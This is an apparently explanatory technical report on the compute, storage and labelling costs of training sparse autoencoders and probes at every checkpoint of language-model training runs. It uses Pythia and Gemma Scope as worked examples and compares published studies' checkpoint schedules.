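# The cost of applying interpretability tools at every checkpoint of a training run

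## Checkpoints, activations and the tools used to read them

Interpretability is the study of which properties of its input a neural network represents and how those representations lead to its output. Most of this work looks at finished models. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, point out that research using sparse autoencoders, one of the field's main tools, has concentrated on fully trained language models, so little is known about how their internal representations first form. A researcher who wants to know when a model learned something has to apply the same tools at many points in its training, which multiplies the cost of the analysis. The researcher also has to track which representations at one point correspond to which at the next, a problem that doesn't arise when studying a single finished model.

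A language model consists of a large set of numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps, each based on a batch of text. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one step. Loading it restores the model as it was at that step, so anyone with the checkpoint can run the model on any text and record what it computes.

The final checkpoint preserves only the end state. Ge and colleagues tracked features, which are roughly recurring patterns in a model's internal state that represent something in the text. One group of features exists in the random network before any training, drops and recovers around step 128, and then slowly decays. A second group begins to form mostly around step 1,000. The final checkpoint alone would show which features survived but not when they formed, and it would show little or nothing of the features that had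 faded. It also wouldn't show whether a feature's meaning had changed. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes features that respond to one word early in training and to a different word, or to a broader concept, by the end.

### Pythia and other public checkpoints

Much of the work on this subject uses Pythia, a set of models that the research group EleutherAI built for studying training. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained eight sizes of model, from 70 million to 12 billion weights. They trained each size twice, once on a public collection of English text called the Pile and once on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicates removed. The model card for EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M* gives the checkpoint schedule, which is the same for every model:

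- step 0, before any training;
- steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling up to 512;
- every 1,000 steps from 1,000 to 143,000, the last being the finished model.

That makes 1 + 10 + 143 = 154 checkpoints. Each training step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), or 2,097,152 tokens in total. Neighbouring late checkpoints are therefore about 2.1 billion tokens apart, and the full run covers about 300 billion tokens.

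The doubling schedule puts eleven checkpoints into the first 0.4% of training, when the model changes fastest. Pythia then has no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000, or between 1,000 and 2,000. Tools can only date an event to the interval between two consecutive checkpoints, so these gaps limit how precisely they can date the start of most later-forming features, which Ge and colleagues place around step 1,000.

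Pythia's other advantage is that every model was trained on its data in a fixed, recorded order. Biderman and colleagues provide software that reconstructs the exact batch used at any training step, so a researcher who sees a change between two checkpoints can look up the text the model was trained on in between. In one case study, they asked whether models do better on questions whose terms occur often in the training data. In models with at least 2.8 billion weights, a correlation appeared only after step 65,000, about 45% of the way through training. The finished models alone would not have shown this timing.

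Several other developers publish checkpoints. Xu and colleagues compiled the following counts, which run to about mid-2025.

| Model family | Sizes | Public checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M–12B | 154 |
| Stanford CRFM GPT-2 | 124M, 355M | 609 |
| Amber | 7B | 360 |
| Crystal | 7B | 143 |
| BLOOM | 176B | 21 |
| OLMo | 1B, 7B | about 1,454 |
| OLMo 2 | 7B, 13B | about 964 |

More developers have since released intermediate checkpoints. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the release of all intermediate checkpoints from that model's training. The model's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, did the same for a later model, Olmo Hybrid, which it announced in a newsletter (Ai2, 2026). The European project OpenEuroLLM is publishing checkpoints of a 9-billion-weight model during training. IFM's *K2-Horizon-7B-GGUF* also comes with intermediate checkpoints. For the largest model in that family,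 *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, IFM has released the final checkpoint and promised the rest.

Leading open-weight models, whose finished weights anyone can download, mostly come without intermediate checkpoints. Xu and colleagues found no public ones for LLaMA-3, Gemma 2 or Qwen 3. When Moonshot AI released its 2.8-trillion-weight Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published the final weights, a technical report and three pieces of training infrastructure, according to Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Lv does not list checkpoints. Outside researchers are therefore largely confined to small models. Ge and colleagues studied models with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights, and Xu and colleagues studied models with 124 million to 1.4 billion. People outside the companies can't easily check whether these findings hold for the largest models.

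### Activations

Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. The model represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers, and each layer takes that vector as input and adds something to it. An activation is the vector at a given layer for a given token. It has 512 entries in Pythia-70M, which has 6 layers, and 4,096 in Pythia-6.9B, which has 32. A 2,048-token passage yields 2,048 activations at each layer. Running the same passage through the next checkpoint yields another 2,048 per layer, with different values because training has changed the weights.

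A single entry of an activation vector often responds to several unrelated kinds of text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from a proposed explanation called superposition, in which the model represents more properties than its vectors have entries by giving each property its own direction in the vector space. These directions cannot all be at right angles, so they interfere with one another, but the interference is tolerable as long as only a few properties are present at any one token. If this explanation is right, a researcher should be able to recover the directions by searching for a large set of directions such that every activation can be rebuilt from only a few of them.

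### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that carries out this search. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation x into a list of feature activations, one number per feature:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are weights belonging to feature i, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction dᵢ per feature, each multiplied by that feature's activation, plus a constant vector c:

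x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts all of these weights, over a large number of activations, to make the following loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with every active feature and is scaled by the constant λ. The vector dᵢ is the feature's decoder direction, and its length ‖dᵢ‖ is the decoder norm. Many SAEs fix every decoder norm at 1. In those that don't, the penalty has to include the norm. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the feature activations and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate.

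A feature is one entry in the SAE's dictionary. It consists of a rule for when the feature is active and a direction that it adds to the reconstruction. The number of features is the dictionary's width. Cunningham and colleagues set the width as a multiple of the activation's size. Their settings include a multiple of two, which gives 1,024 features for Pythia-70M. Dictionaries have since become much wider. Pythia-160M's activations have 768 entries, and Ge and colleagues used up to 128 times as many features, or 98,304.

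A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose activations have three entries, the dictionary has 20 features, c is zero and every decoder norm is 1. For the activation (3.1, 5.0, 1.6) the encoder returns zero for all features except two. Feature 4 has activation 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). Feature 17 has activation 2 and direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). The decoder computes

5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3.0, 5.2, 1.6)

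which misses the original by (0.1, −0.2, 0). The reconstruction loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With λ at 0.5 the sparsity penalty is 0.5 × (5 + 2) = 3.5. A third feature pointing exactly along the leftover error would need an activation of about 0.22 to remove it, which would save 0.05 and cost 0.11. At this price the small error stays and the description remains at two features. Some newer SAEs drop the penalty and impose sparsity directly: the TopK design keeps the k largest feature activations for each token and sets the others to zero.

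Features don't come with meanings, so researchers work these out afterwards from the text on which each feature is most active. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that is active almost only on apostrophes. When they removed its contribution from the activation, the prediction that fell most was the letter "s", which commonly follows an apostrophe. To label features in bulk, they had a language model write a description of each feature and then use the description to predict where the feature would be active. They scored each description by how well the predictions matched the feature's actual activity. The scores varied widely, with 0.55 for a feature described as words beginning with "w" and 0.19 for one described as legal terms. Researchers have to repeat this labelling for every new dictionary.

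Explained variance and L0 together summarise how well a dictionary works. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the dictionary reconstructs. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 10 from their mean, and the reconstructions leave an average squared error of 2, the explained variance is 0.8. L0 is the average number of features active per token; the token in the toy case has two. Each number means little without the other, because a dictionary can usually reconstruct more by using more features per token. Ge and colleagues found that wider dictionaries reconstruct activations better at the same L0.

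Researchers studying a model across training need to know both numbers at every checkpoint. If a dictionary fits step 2,000 poorly and step 3,000 well, it may miss a feature at the first step and find it at the second. The feature will then seem to have appeared between the two steps, even though only the fit has improved.

### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a labelled property from activations. To test whether a model's activations encode that the subject of "The keys to the cabinet" is plural, a researcher collects many such phrases, labels each one singular or plural, and fits a logistic regression that predicts the label from the activation. High accuracy on phrases not used in the fitting means that a linear rule can read the information from the activations. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, fitted such probes separately at each of 32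 Pythia checkpoints.

A probe needs labels and measures only the property its designer chose. SAEs work without labels and may reveal properties nobody was looking for, but their features have no fixed identity across checkpoints. A probe's property stays the same throughout training. "Singular or plural" means the same thing at step 1,000 as at step 100,000, so the accuracies can be plotted directly on one graph.

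### Two separate problems

The first problem is the number of SAEs to train. An SAE fits the activations it was trained on, and these change as the model does. Ge and colleagues found that most features change direction sharply around step 1,000, ending up almost at right angles to their earlier direction. An SAE trained on the finished model therefore describes an early checkpoint poorly. The straightforward remedy is to train new SAEs at every checkpoint, usually one per layer. Pythia-70M has 154 checkpoints and 6 layers, so it would need 924 SAEs. Pythia-6.9B has the same number of checkpoints but 32 layers, so it would need 4,928.

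The second problem would remain even with unlimited compute. The features of an SAE have no natural order. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) points out that rearranging the encoder's and decoder's features in the same way changes only their numbering, not the features themselves or the function the SAE computes. In the toy dictionary, feature 17 could swap places with feature 5 without changing any reconstruction. Twenty features can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, and nothing makes separate SAE training runs settle on the same one, so a shared number doesn't show that feature 17 at step 3,000 and feature 17 at step 4,000 are the same feature.

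The two dictionaries generally hold different features, even when the model has not changed, so comparing them takes more than sorting their features into a common order. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in SAE training, above all the starting weights. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changed only the seed, and got partly different sets of features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev et al. (2026) estimated the probability that a feature similar to a given one reappears in an independent run, and found that some features are stable across seeds and others are not. So when a feature at step 4,000 has no counterpart at step 3,000, the model may have learned something in between, or the two SAE runs may have found different features by chance. He et al. call matching separately trained dictionaries error-prone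 for this reason.

Analysing ten checkpoints instead of 154 reduces the compute needed by more than 90%, but the ten dictionaries still number their features independently. Ge and colleagues addressed the numbering with a crosscoder, a single dictionary that has a separate encoder and decoder for each checkpoint but uses one set of feature activations for all of them, so feature 17 is the same feature at every checkpoint. The crosscoder still has to train on activations from every checkpoint it covers. To limit the compute, they used 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints.

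## What a dictionary costs at one checkpoint, and at all of them

Training an SAE at a checkpoint requires running the model over text to collect activations, then training the dictionary on them. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward et al., 2026) estimates the compute for both steps with a standard rule of thumb that extends easily to many checkpoints.

### The cost formula

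A forward pass computes a model's output from its input, using each weight in about one multiplication and one addition per token. Running a model with N weights on D tokens therefore takes about 2ND FLOPs (arithmetic operations). Training also includes a backward pass, which computes how the loss would change with each weight and takes about twice as many FLOPs as the forward pass, so training takes about 6ND FLOPs in total.

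Collecting activations leaves the language model's weights alone, so it needs only the forward pass, at 2ND. The dictionary does have to be trained. If it has P weights, that costs 6PD:

cost of one dictionary = 2ND + 6PD

An SAE's encoder and decoder each have one weight for every pairing of a feature with an entry of the activation. For activations with d entries and a dictionary of width w, the number of parameters is P = 2dw, plus a negligible number of constants.

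Hu and colleagues apply this to a model with 7.6 billion weights, 28 layers and activations of 3,584 entries, using 380 million tokens. Collecting the activations takes 5.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Training an SAE with 8,192 features at every layer adds 3.7 × 10¹⁸. With 32,768 features per layer, training the SAEs takes 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, well over twice as much as running the model, because the 28 SAEs together have 6.6 billion weights.

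A single forward pass produces the activations at every layer, so SAEs at different layers can share the 2ND. So can several SAEs at the same layer that differ only in seed or settings. Checkpoints can't share it, because each produces different activations. With C checkpoints, L layers and R training runs per layer, the total is

C × (2ND + 6RLPD)

R counts every seed and every setting tried. Pretraining the model on T tokens cost 6NT. Dividing one by the other gives

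analysis ÷ pretraining = (C × D ÷ T) × (1/3 + R × L × P ÷ N)

The first bracket compares the tokens used in the analysis with those used in pretraining. The second depends mostly on how large the dictionaries are compared with the model.

### Worked examples: Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B

Pythia-160M has 12 layers and activations of 768 entries. Pretraining it on 300 billion tokens took about 6 × (1.6 × 10⁸) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 2.9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Suppose a researcher trains one SAE of width 24,576 per layer on 800 million tokens:

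- Each SAE has 2 × 768 × 24,576 = 37.7 million weights.
- Collecting activations costs 2 × (1.6 × 10⁸) × (8 × 10⁸) = 2.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs per checkpoint.
- Training one SAE costs 6 × (3.77 × 10⁷) × (8 × 10⁸) = 1.8 × 10¹⁷.

A dictionary for one layer takes 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs at one checkpoint and 6.7 × 10¹⁹ at all 154, or 0.23 times the compute used for pretraining. Covering all 12 layers takes one forward pass and 12 SAEs per checkpoint, or 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Over 154 checkpoints, the total is 3.7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or 1.3 times the pretraining compute. The table repeats the calculation for Pythia-6.9B with SAEs of width 32,768.

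| | Pythia-160M | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 32 |
| Entries per activation | 768 | 4,096 |
| Dictionary width | 24,576 | 32,768 |
| Weights per SAE | 37.7 million | 268 million |
| Collecting activations, one checkpoint | 2.6 × 10¹⁷ | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| Training one SAE | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| One layer, 154 checkpoints | 6.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| All layers, 154 checkpoints | 3.7 × 10²⁰ | 8.0 × 10²¹ |
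| Pretraining | 2.9 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 × 10²² |
| One layer ÷ pretraining | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| All layers ÷ pretraining | 1.30 | 0.65 |

Analysing the larger model takes less compute relative to its pretraining, mostly because its dictionaries are narrower for its size. The SAE for Pythia-160M has 32 features per activation entry, while the one for Pythia-6.9B has only eight. A Pythia layer has about 12d² weights, and an SAE with k features per entry has 2kd², so an SAE has more than five times as many weights as its layer at k = 32 and 1.3 times as many at k = 8. With 32 features per entry, each SAE for Pythia-6.9B would have a width of 131,072, and analysing all layers would take 2.2 times as much compute as pretraining.

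The one-layer ratio would fall slightly even at equal k, from 0.23 to 0.20, because one layer is a smaller part of a 32-layer model than of a 12-layer one.

### What decides whether analysis costs more than training

The compute needed for analysis is proportional to the number of training tokens per dictionary, which varies widely between studies. Hu and colleagues used 380 million, while the SAEs in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection, described below, used between 4 and 16 billion. At 8 billion, the all-layer ratios of analysis to pretraining compute rise from 1.3 to 13 for Pythia-160M and from 0.65 to 6.5 for Pythia-6.9B. Analysis and pretraining take equal compute at about 620 million tokens per dictionary for the smaller model and 1.2 billion for the larger. This report later discusses how few tokens are enough and whether starting from an already trained dictionary reduces that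 number.

Repeated runs matter nearly as much. Three seeds per layer would raise the ratios to 3.6 and 1.7. Trying five sparsity levels with each seed would make 15 runs per layer and raise the ratios to about 18 and 8. Researchers can avoid much of this by tuning the settings at a few checkpoints and using them at the rest. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) rescaled each layer's activations to a common average size before training, which made settings carry over more reliably between layers. The same rescaling might help across checkpoints, though a setting that gives an L0 of 50 at one checkpoint could still give a different L0 at another.

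Sharing one forward pass across layers saves the most compute for large models. Rerunning Pythia-6.9B separately for each of its 32 layers would raise the compute for the analysis from 0.65 to 4.9 times that of pretraining. For Pythia-160M, it would rise from 1.3 to 2.8 times. A researcher interested in a single layer can save compute by stopping the forward pass there. For a layer halfway through Pythia-6.9B, this nearly halves the compute for the whole analysis, from 0.15 to about 0.08 of pretraining.

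The formula is approximate. It leaves out the part of the attention computation that grows with the length of the text, and its result depends on which weights N includes. Pythia models are named for their total number of weights, but Biderman and colleagues recommend excluding the embedding weights, which convert tokens to vectors and back, from a model's size. Nearly half of Pythia-160M's weights are embedding weights. Without them, its all-layer ratio is 2.3, while Pythia-6.9B's barely changes, at 0.68. The true ratio for Pythia-160M is between 1.3 and 2.3, because converting tokens to vectors is only a lookup, but converting vectors back to tokens takes substantial computation.

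However, 6PD assumes that every feature takes part in every step of the calculation. In a TopK SAE, only a few dozen features are active for each token. The encoder has to compute all the feature activations to find the largest, but the remaining steps could use only the active features, which would reduce the total from 6PD to little more than PD. The ratio for all layers of Pythia-160M would then be about 0.33. Graphics processors (GPUs) handle such scattered calculations less efficiently than large regular ones, so the saving in time would be smaller. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) used code that skips inactive features to make dictionaries spanning several layers practical.

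The last factor is the length of pretraining. Training a model of the same size on ten times as many tokens, with the same number of saved checkpoints, reduces every ratio tenfold. The analysis still costs the same, so an outside researcher who didn't pay for the pretraining saves nothing.

### Measured training times

FLOPs don't translate directly into hours, because hardware rarely runs at full speed. Hu and colleagues trained a related kind of dictionary that models what fine-tuning changed inside a 7-billion-weight model, which took about four and a half days on two A100 GPUs, or 216 GPU-hours. They estimate that this more compute-intensive procedure takes 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. That implies each GPU ran at about 62 trillion FLOPs per second, a fifth of the A100's rated maximum of 312 trillion.

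Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, report SAE training times on a single A100: 2.1 hours for GPT-2 Large, 4.8 for Pythia-1B and 8.2 for Gemma-2-2B. They used a billion tokens and 16 features per activation entry. These times are too short for training an SAE at every layer on a billion tokens each. For the 16 layers of Pythia-1B, dictionary training alone would take 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, or more than 11 hours at the A100's maximum speed. In part of the training for their own method, Kaneko and colleagues divided the billion tokens among the layers, so each layer of GPT-2 Large received about 28 million. The reported figures are best read as the time needed for a billion tokens of dictionary training in total, whether one layer gets all the tokens or many layers share them.

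On that reading, training one SAE at each of Pythia-1B's 154 checkpoints would take about 740 GPU-hours. If the 4.8 hours include running the model, the GPU averaged about 160 trillion FLOPs per second, more than twice the rate in Hu and colleagues' work. These two rates give a rough range for the worked examples. Training SAEs on every layer of Pythia-160M at every checkpoint would take 640 to 1,700 GPU-hours, which a university group could manage. Doing the same for Pythia-6.9B would take 14,000 to 36,000 GPU-hours, or 9 to 24 weeks on nine GPUs.

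Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,072 features on Gemma 2 9B. One batch of 4,096 tokens took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that speed, training one SAE on 8 billion tokens takes about 24 hours, or 195 chip-hours. Training one at each of 154 checkpoints would take about 30,000 chip-hours for a single layer, not counting extra seeds or tuning.

### The Gemma Scope suites

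Gemma Scope, one of the largest published SAE projects, covers finished models thoroughly. Google DeepMind released it in 2024 with SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and a few layers of the 27B model. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at three places in each of these layers. They released more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting the versions with different sparsity. The work took more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights that OpenAI trained on 300 billion tokens. By the 6NT rule, 20% of GPT-3's training compute is about 6 × 10²² FLOPs.

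According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), the suite took about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B. That figure covers only finished models. A suite of the same size at each of 154 checkpoints would take about 23 times the compute of training Gemma 2 9B, and suites at seven checkpoints would take slightly more than the training.

The Pythia-6.9B example uses 0.4% of pretraining compute per checkpoint. Gemma Scope's share is far higher because most of its SAEs were trained on ten times as many tokens, and because it covers three places per layer instead of one and includes several widths and sparsity levels. A study of how a model changes during training could leave out most of these extras. Its results would then depend on one choice of width and sparsity, and the researchers couldn't tell whether another choice would have placed a feature's appearance at a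 different checkpoint.

Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025. It covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion weights, in both the pretrained and the chat versions. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) puts the stored data at about 110 petabytes and the trained weights at over a trillion. The Pythia-6.9B example would produce a similar number of weights, 1.3 trillion, from 4,928 SAEs with 268 million weights each. Like its predecessor, the suite includes no intermediate checkpoints. For SAEs, McDougall and colleagues trained extra seeds at only four layers of each model, and for only one combination of width and L0.

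### Storing activations or computing them again

Activations take up far more space than the text that produces them. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 entries. A token of text takes 2 bytes to store. Its activation at one layer takes 8,192 bytes in a 16-bit format, 4,096 times as much.

In the 32-bit format that Lieberum and colleagues used, the worked examples need the following space for 800 million tokens.

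| | Pythia-160M | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, one checkpoint | 2.5 terabytes | 13 terabytes |
| All layers, one checkpoint | 29 terabytes | 420 terabytes |
| All layers, 154 checkpoints | 4.5 petabytes | 65 petabytes |

A 16-bit format halves these figures. A researcher training separate SAEs never has to store the whole bottom row at once, since they can delete one checkpoint's activations before processing the next. A crosscoder trains on the activations of all its checkpoints for the same token together, so they can't be deleted one checkpoint at a time.

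Whether activations are worth storing depends on how often they will be used. Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes (22 petabytes) of them to disk. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days usually costs at most a tenth as much as recomputing them once. With the activations stored, they could retrain SAEs and vary the sparsity without rerunning the model.

Stored activations also have to be read quickly, because an SAE is small enough to process a batch in a fraction of a second. Training a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B required reading more than 1 gibibyte per second to avoid delays. At 1 gibibyte per second, reading the activations for one layer and checkpoint of Pythia-6.9B takes about 3.4 hours. Repeating that for all 4,928 SAEs, one after another, would take nearly two years. Lieberum and colleagues spread the reading over many servers and shared one stream of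 data among several training runs at the same layer, so extra seeds or sparsity levels added little reading.

*Llama Scope* (He et al.) trained its SAEs without first saving activations to disk. The language model fills a buffer in memory with activations, and the SAE trains on them in random order. When half the buffer is used up, the model refills it. A single A100 can train an SAE on the 8-billion-weight model this way. The paper estimates that saving the activations first would have required about 2 terabytes of disk space and a reading speed of at least 500 megabytes per second. The drawback is that the model had to repeat its forward passes for each of the two SAE widths trained at each place in the model.

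The buffer method suits a series of checkpoints better than a single model. Lieberum and colleagues note that computing activations on the fly makes sense when the exact settings are known in advance, and a researcher who has tuned the settings at a few checkpoints knows them for the rest. However, the SAEs for all layers can share a forward pass only if they are in memory together. Standard training in 32-bit numbers keeps four values for each weight: the weight, its gradient (the direction and size of the correction it needs) and two running averages of past gradients. That takes 16 bytes per weight, or about 137 gigabytes for the 32 SAEs of Pythia-6.9B, which is more than an 80-gigabyte A100 holds. The 12 SAEs of Pythia-160M need only 7 gigabytes.

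### Training in lower precision

Storing numbers in fewer bits reduces memory and time. The most detailed test for SAEs is *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a post by chanind-goodfire published by the interpretability company Goodfire. It compares full 32-bit precision with ten lower-precision settings, mainly using SAEs with 32,768 features trained on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. In these tests, the part sensitive to lower precision was the optimizer state, which consists of running averages.

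At a width of 262,144, full 32-bit training took 49.6 gibibytes of memory and 0.179 seconds per batch of 4,096 tokens on one H100 GPU. With 16-bit weights and an 8-bit optimizer state, it took 22.5 gibibytes and 0.127 seconds. This cuts training time for 800 million tokens from 9.7 hours to 6.9, which saves about 430 GPU-hours per layer over 154 checkpoints. The memory savings may matter more, since they could let more layers train side by side and share a forward pass.

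These changes don't speed up the forward pass, so the total saving depends on how much of the compute goes to dictionary training. In the Pythia-6.9B example with all layers, dictionary training makes up about 79% of the FLOPs. If time is proportional to FLOPs, the faster training saves about 23% of the total time. With only one layer, the forward pass makes up 90% of the FLOPs and the saving is about 3%.

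The 8-bit optimizer state did not detectably lower the SAE's score on a standard test, which fits probes to the SAE's features for 113 classification tasks and scores them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score fell by 0.0027 on Gemma, less than the 0.0056 spread between full-precision runs with different seeds. But on the tokens at the start of a sequence, where Gemma's activations are about 14 times their usual size, the reconstruction error was 23 times that of a full-precision SAE. These tokens had been excluded from training, so the SAE had to generalise to them. Stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that small updates aren't always lost, reduced the error to about twice the full-precision level. It used no extra memory and took about 1.6% more time.

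This weakness is a particular concern when comparing checkpoints. In these tests the failure appeared only on unusually large activations, and activation sizes can change during training. A low-precision SAE might therefore reconstruct certain tokens well at an early checkpoint and badly at a later one, which could look like a change in what the model represents. Using the same precision at every checkpoint wouldn't prevent this. Training a full-precision SAE as well at a few checkpoints and comparing the two SAEs' errors on large activations would reveal it.

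A second failure affects SAEs in which each feature has a learned threshold below which it counts as inactive, the type used in both Gemma Scope suites. With identical settings, the full-precision SAE had an average of 17 active features per token (its L0), and the one with an 8-bit optimizer state had 70. The problem was not visible in the training loss. Keeping the optimizer state for the thresholds in full precision largely fixed it, although chanind-goodfire tested this with only one seed and a shortened run. Researchers who change the precision therefore need to check L0 at every checkpoint afterward, since a fourfold difference would obscure most comparisons between features.

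### Labelling the features

The number of features to label grows with the number of checkpoints. The Pythia-160M example yields 24,576 × 12 × 154 ≈ 45 million features, and the Pythia-6.9B example yields 161 million. Many will be near-copies of features at neighbouring checkpoints, but researchers can't know which labels to reuse until the features have been matched.

Hu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini sort all of the more than 165,000 features in one of their dictionaries into broad classes. For each feature, they gave it up to ten passages on which the feature was most active, along with the tokens the feature made more likely. In *Llama Scope*, He and colleagues instead had GPT-4o describe and score a random sample of 768 features, using 20 passages for each.

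A rough calculation shows why nobody would label every feature. Suppose a labelling model with 8 billion weights processes 1,000 tokens per feature. Labelling the 45 million features for Pythia-160M would then take 2 × (8 × 10⁹) × (4.5 × 10¹⁰) = 7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. That is nearly twice the compute needed to train all the model's SAEs and 2.5 times the compute needed to pretrain the model itself. For Pythia-6.9B, the same assumptions give 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, about a third of the compute needed to train its SAEs. Sampling 768 features at each of 154 checkpoints would require about 118,000 labels, fewer than Hu and colleagues produced for a single dictionary. A sample can show how the mix of features changes during training. To follow a particular feature, a researcher can label it at one checkpoint and look for its counterparts at the others, but the result then depends on how well the matching works.

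## Choosing which checkpoints to analyse

The simplest way to reduce compute is to analyse fewer checkpoints. Ge et al. and Xu et al. sampled checkpoints densely early in training and sparsely later. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) instead ran a low-compute test on every checkpoint and trained dictionaries on only a few. The table shows all three selections applied to the earlier Pythia-160M example, with one SAE per layer. Using all 154 checkpoints in that example takes 1.3 times the compute of pretraining.

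| | Ge and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Bayazit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints kept, of 154 | 32 | 57 | 4 |
| Kept before step 10,000, of 20 | 20 | 20 | 3 |
| Longest gap between them | 14,000 steps | 5,000 steps | 141,000 steps |
| SAE compute ÷ pretraining | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.03 |

Wider gaps make it harder to match features between separately trained dictionaries, because the model changes more from one chosen checkpoint to the next.

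### Schedules fixed in advance

To see early changes in detail, Ge and colleagues kept every checkpoint before step 10,000, then four between steps 14,000 and 34,000 and eight between 47,000 and 143,000. Twenty of the 32 checkpoints therefore come from the first 7% of training. For Pythia, He and colleagues used the same split and listed the exact steps. From step 34,000 on, their checkpoints are 13,000 or 14,000 steps (up to 29 billion tokens) apart. They fixed the list before fitting any dictionary, so they couldn't favour checkpoints that gave a cleaner result.

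Xu and colleagues use a schedule made of segments. Segment i starts at checkpoint number aᵢ and takes every dᵢ-th checkpoint until it has nᵢ of them. The next segment starts where this one stops:

aᵢ₊₁ = aᵢ + dᵢnᵢ

The Pythia-410M analysis uses two segments of the 154 checkpoints, which are numbered from 0 to 153. The first segment includes every checkpoint from 0 to 32, which is step 22,000. The second includes every fifth checkpoint from 33 to 148, or every 5,000 steps from 23,000 to 138,000. Together they contain 33 + 24 = 57 checkpoints. The total is probably 58, because the analysis also reports results for the final checkpoint, which neither segment includes.

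Xu and colleagues space checkpoints further apart late in training because features change more slowly then. Spacing matters more for their method than for most because it uses a warm start, training each dictionary from the finished weights of the previous one. They prove that, under idealised assumptions, one training step moves an activation by less than a small distance ε. Activations at checkpoints n steps apart can then differ by up to nε, so widening the gap from 1,000 to 5,000 steps allows five times as much change. They list sparse checkpoints among the reasons their method can't follow every early feature to the end of training.

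A checkpoint schedule that suits one model may not suit another. He et al. found that the matrix Pythia uses to turn activations into predictions reorganises most between steps 512 and 1,600. In OLMo-2-7B, the strongest reorganisation came between steps 9,000 and 28,000, although it was not clearly distinguishable from chance (p = 0.12), and only four of the 32 checkpoints they used for that model fall in this range. The two periods are much closer as a share of training, at 0.4–1.1% for Pythia and 1–3% for OLMo-2-7B. A researcher adapting a schedule to a new model would probably do better to copy the fractions of training than the step numbers.

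### A cheap scan before the costly analysis

Bayazit and colleagues chose checkpoints by looking for abrupt changes, using subject–verb agreement as the test task. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run every checkpoint on short sentence openings that have one right and one wrong continuation, such as "The octopi" followed by "have" or "has", and record the accuracy.
2. Record the middle-layer activations on the same openings. For every pair of checkpoints, compute the average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
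3. Plot both measures against training tokens and pick the checkpoints where either one shifts.
4. Add the final checkpoint, and train crosscoders on pairs and triplets of the chosen checkpoints.

For Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B, the openings came from BLiMP, a collection of paired English sentences that differ in one point of grammar. For BLOOM-1B, which is multilingual, they came from a similar collection in several languages.

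| Model | Chosen checkpoints, in training tokens | What the scan found |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion | Accuracy rises from about 50%, which is chance, to over 90% by 4 billion, with a smaller bend at 1 billion |
| OLMo-1B | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion | Shifts at 2 and 4 billion; accuracy mostly levels off after 33 billion, but activations keep changing |
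| BLOOM-1B | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion | Accuracy jumps at 6 billion, by different amounts in different languages, and levels off after 55 billion |

At roughly 2 million tokens per step, the Pythia-1B choices are steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000.

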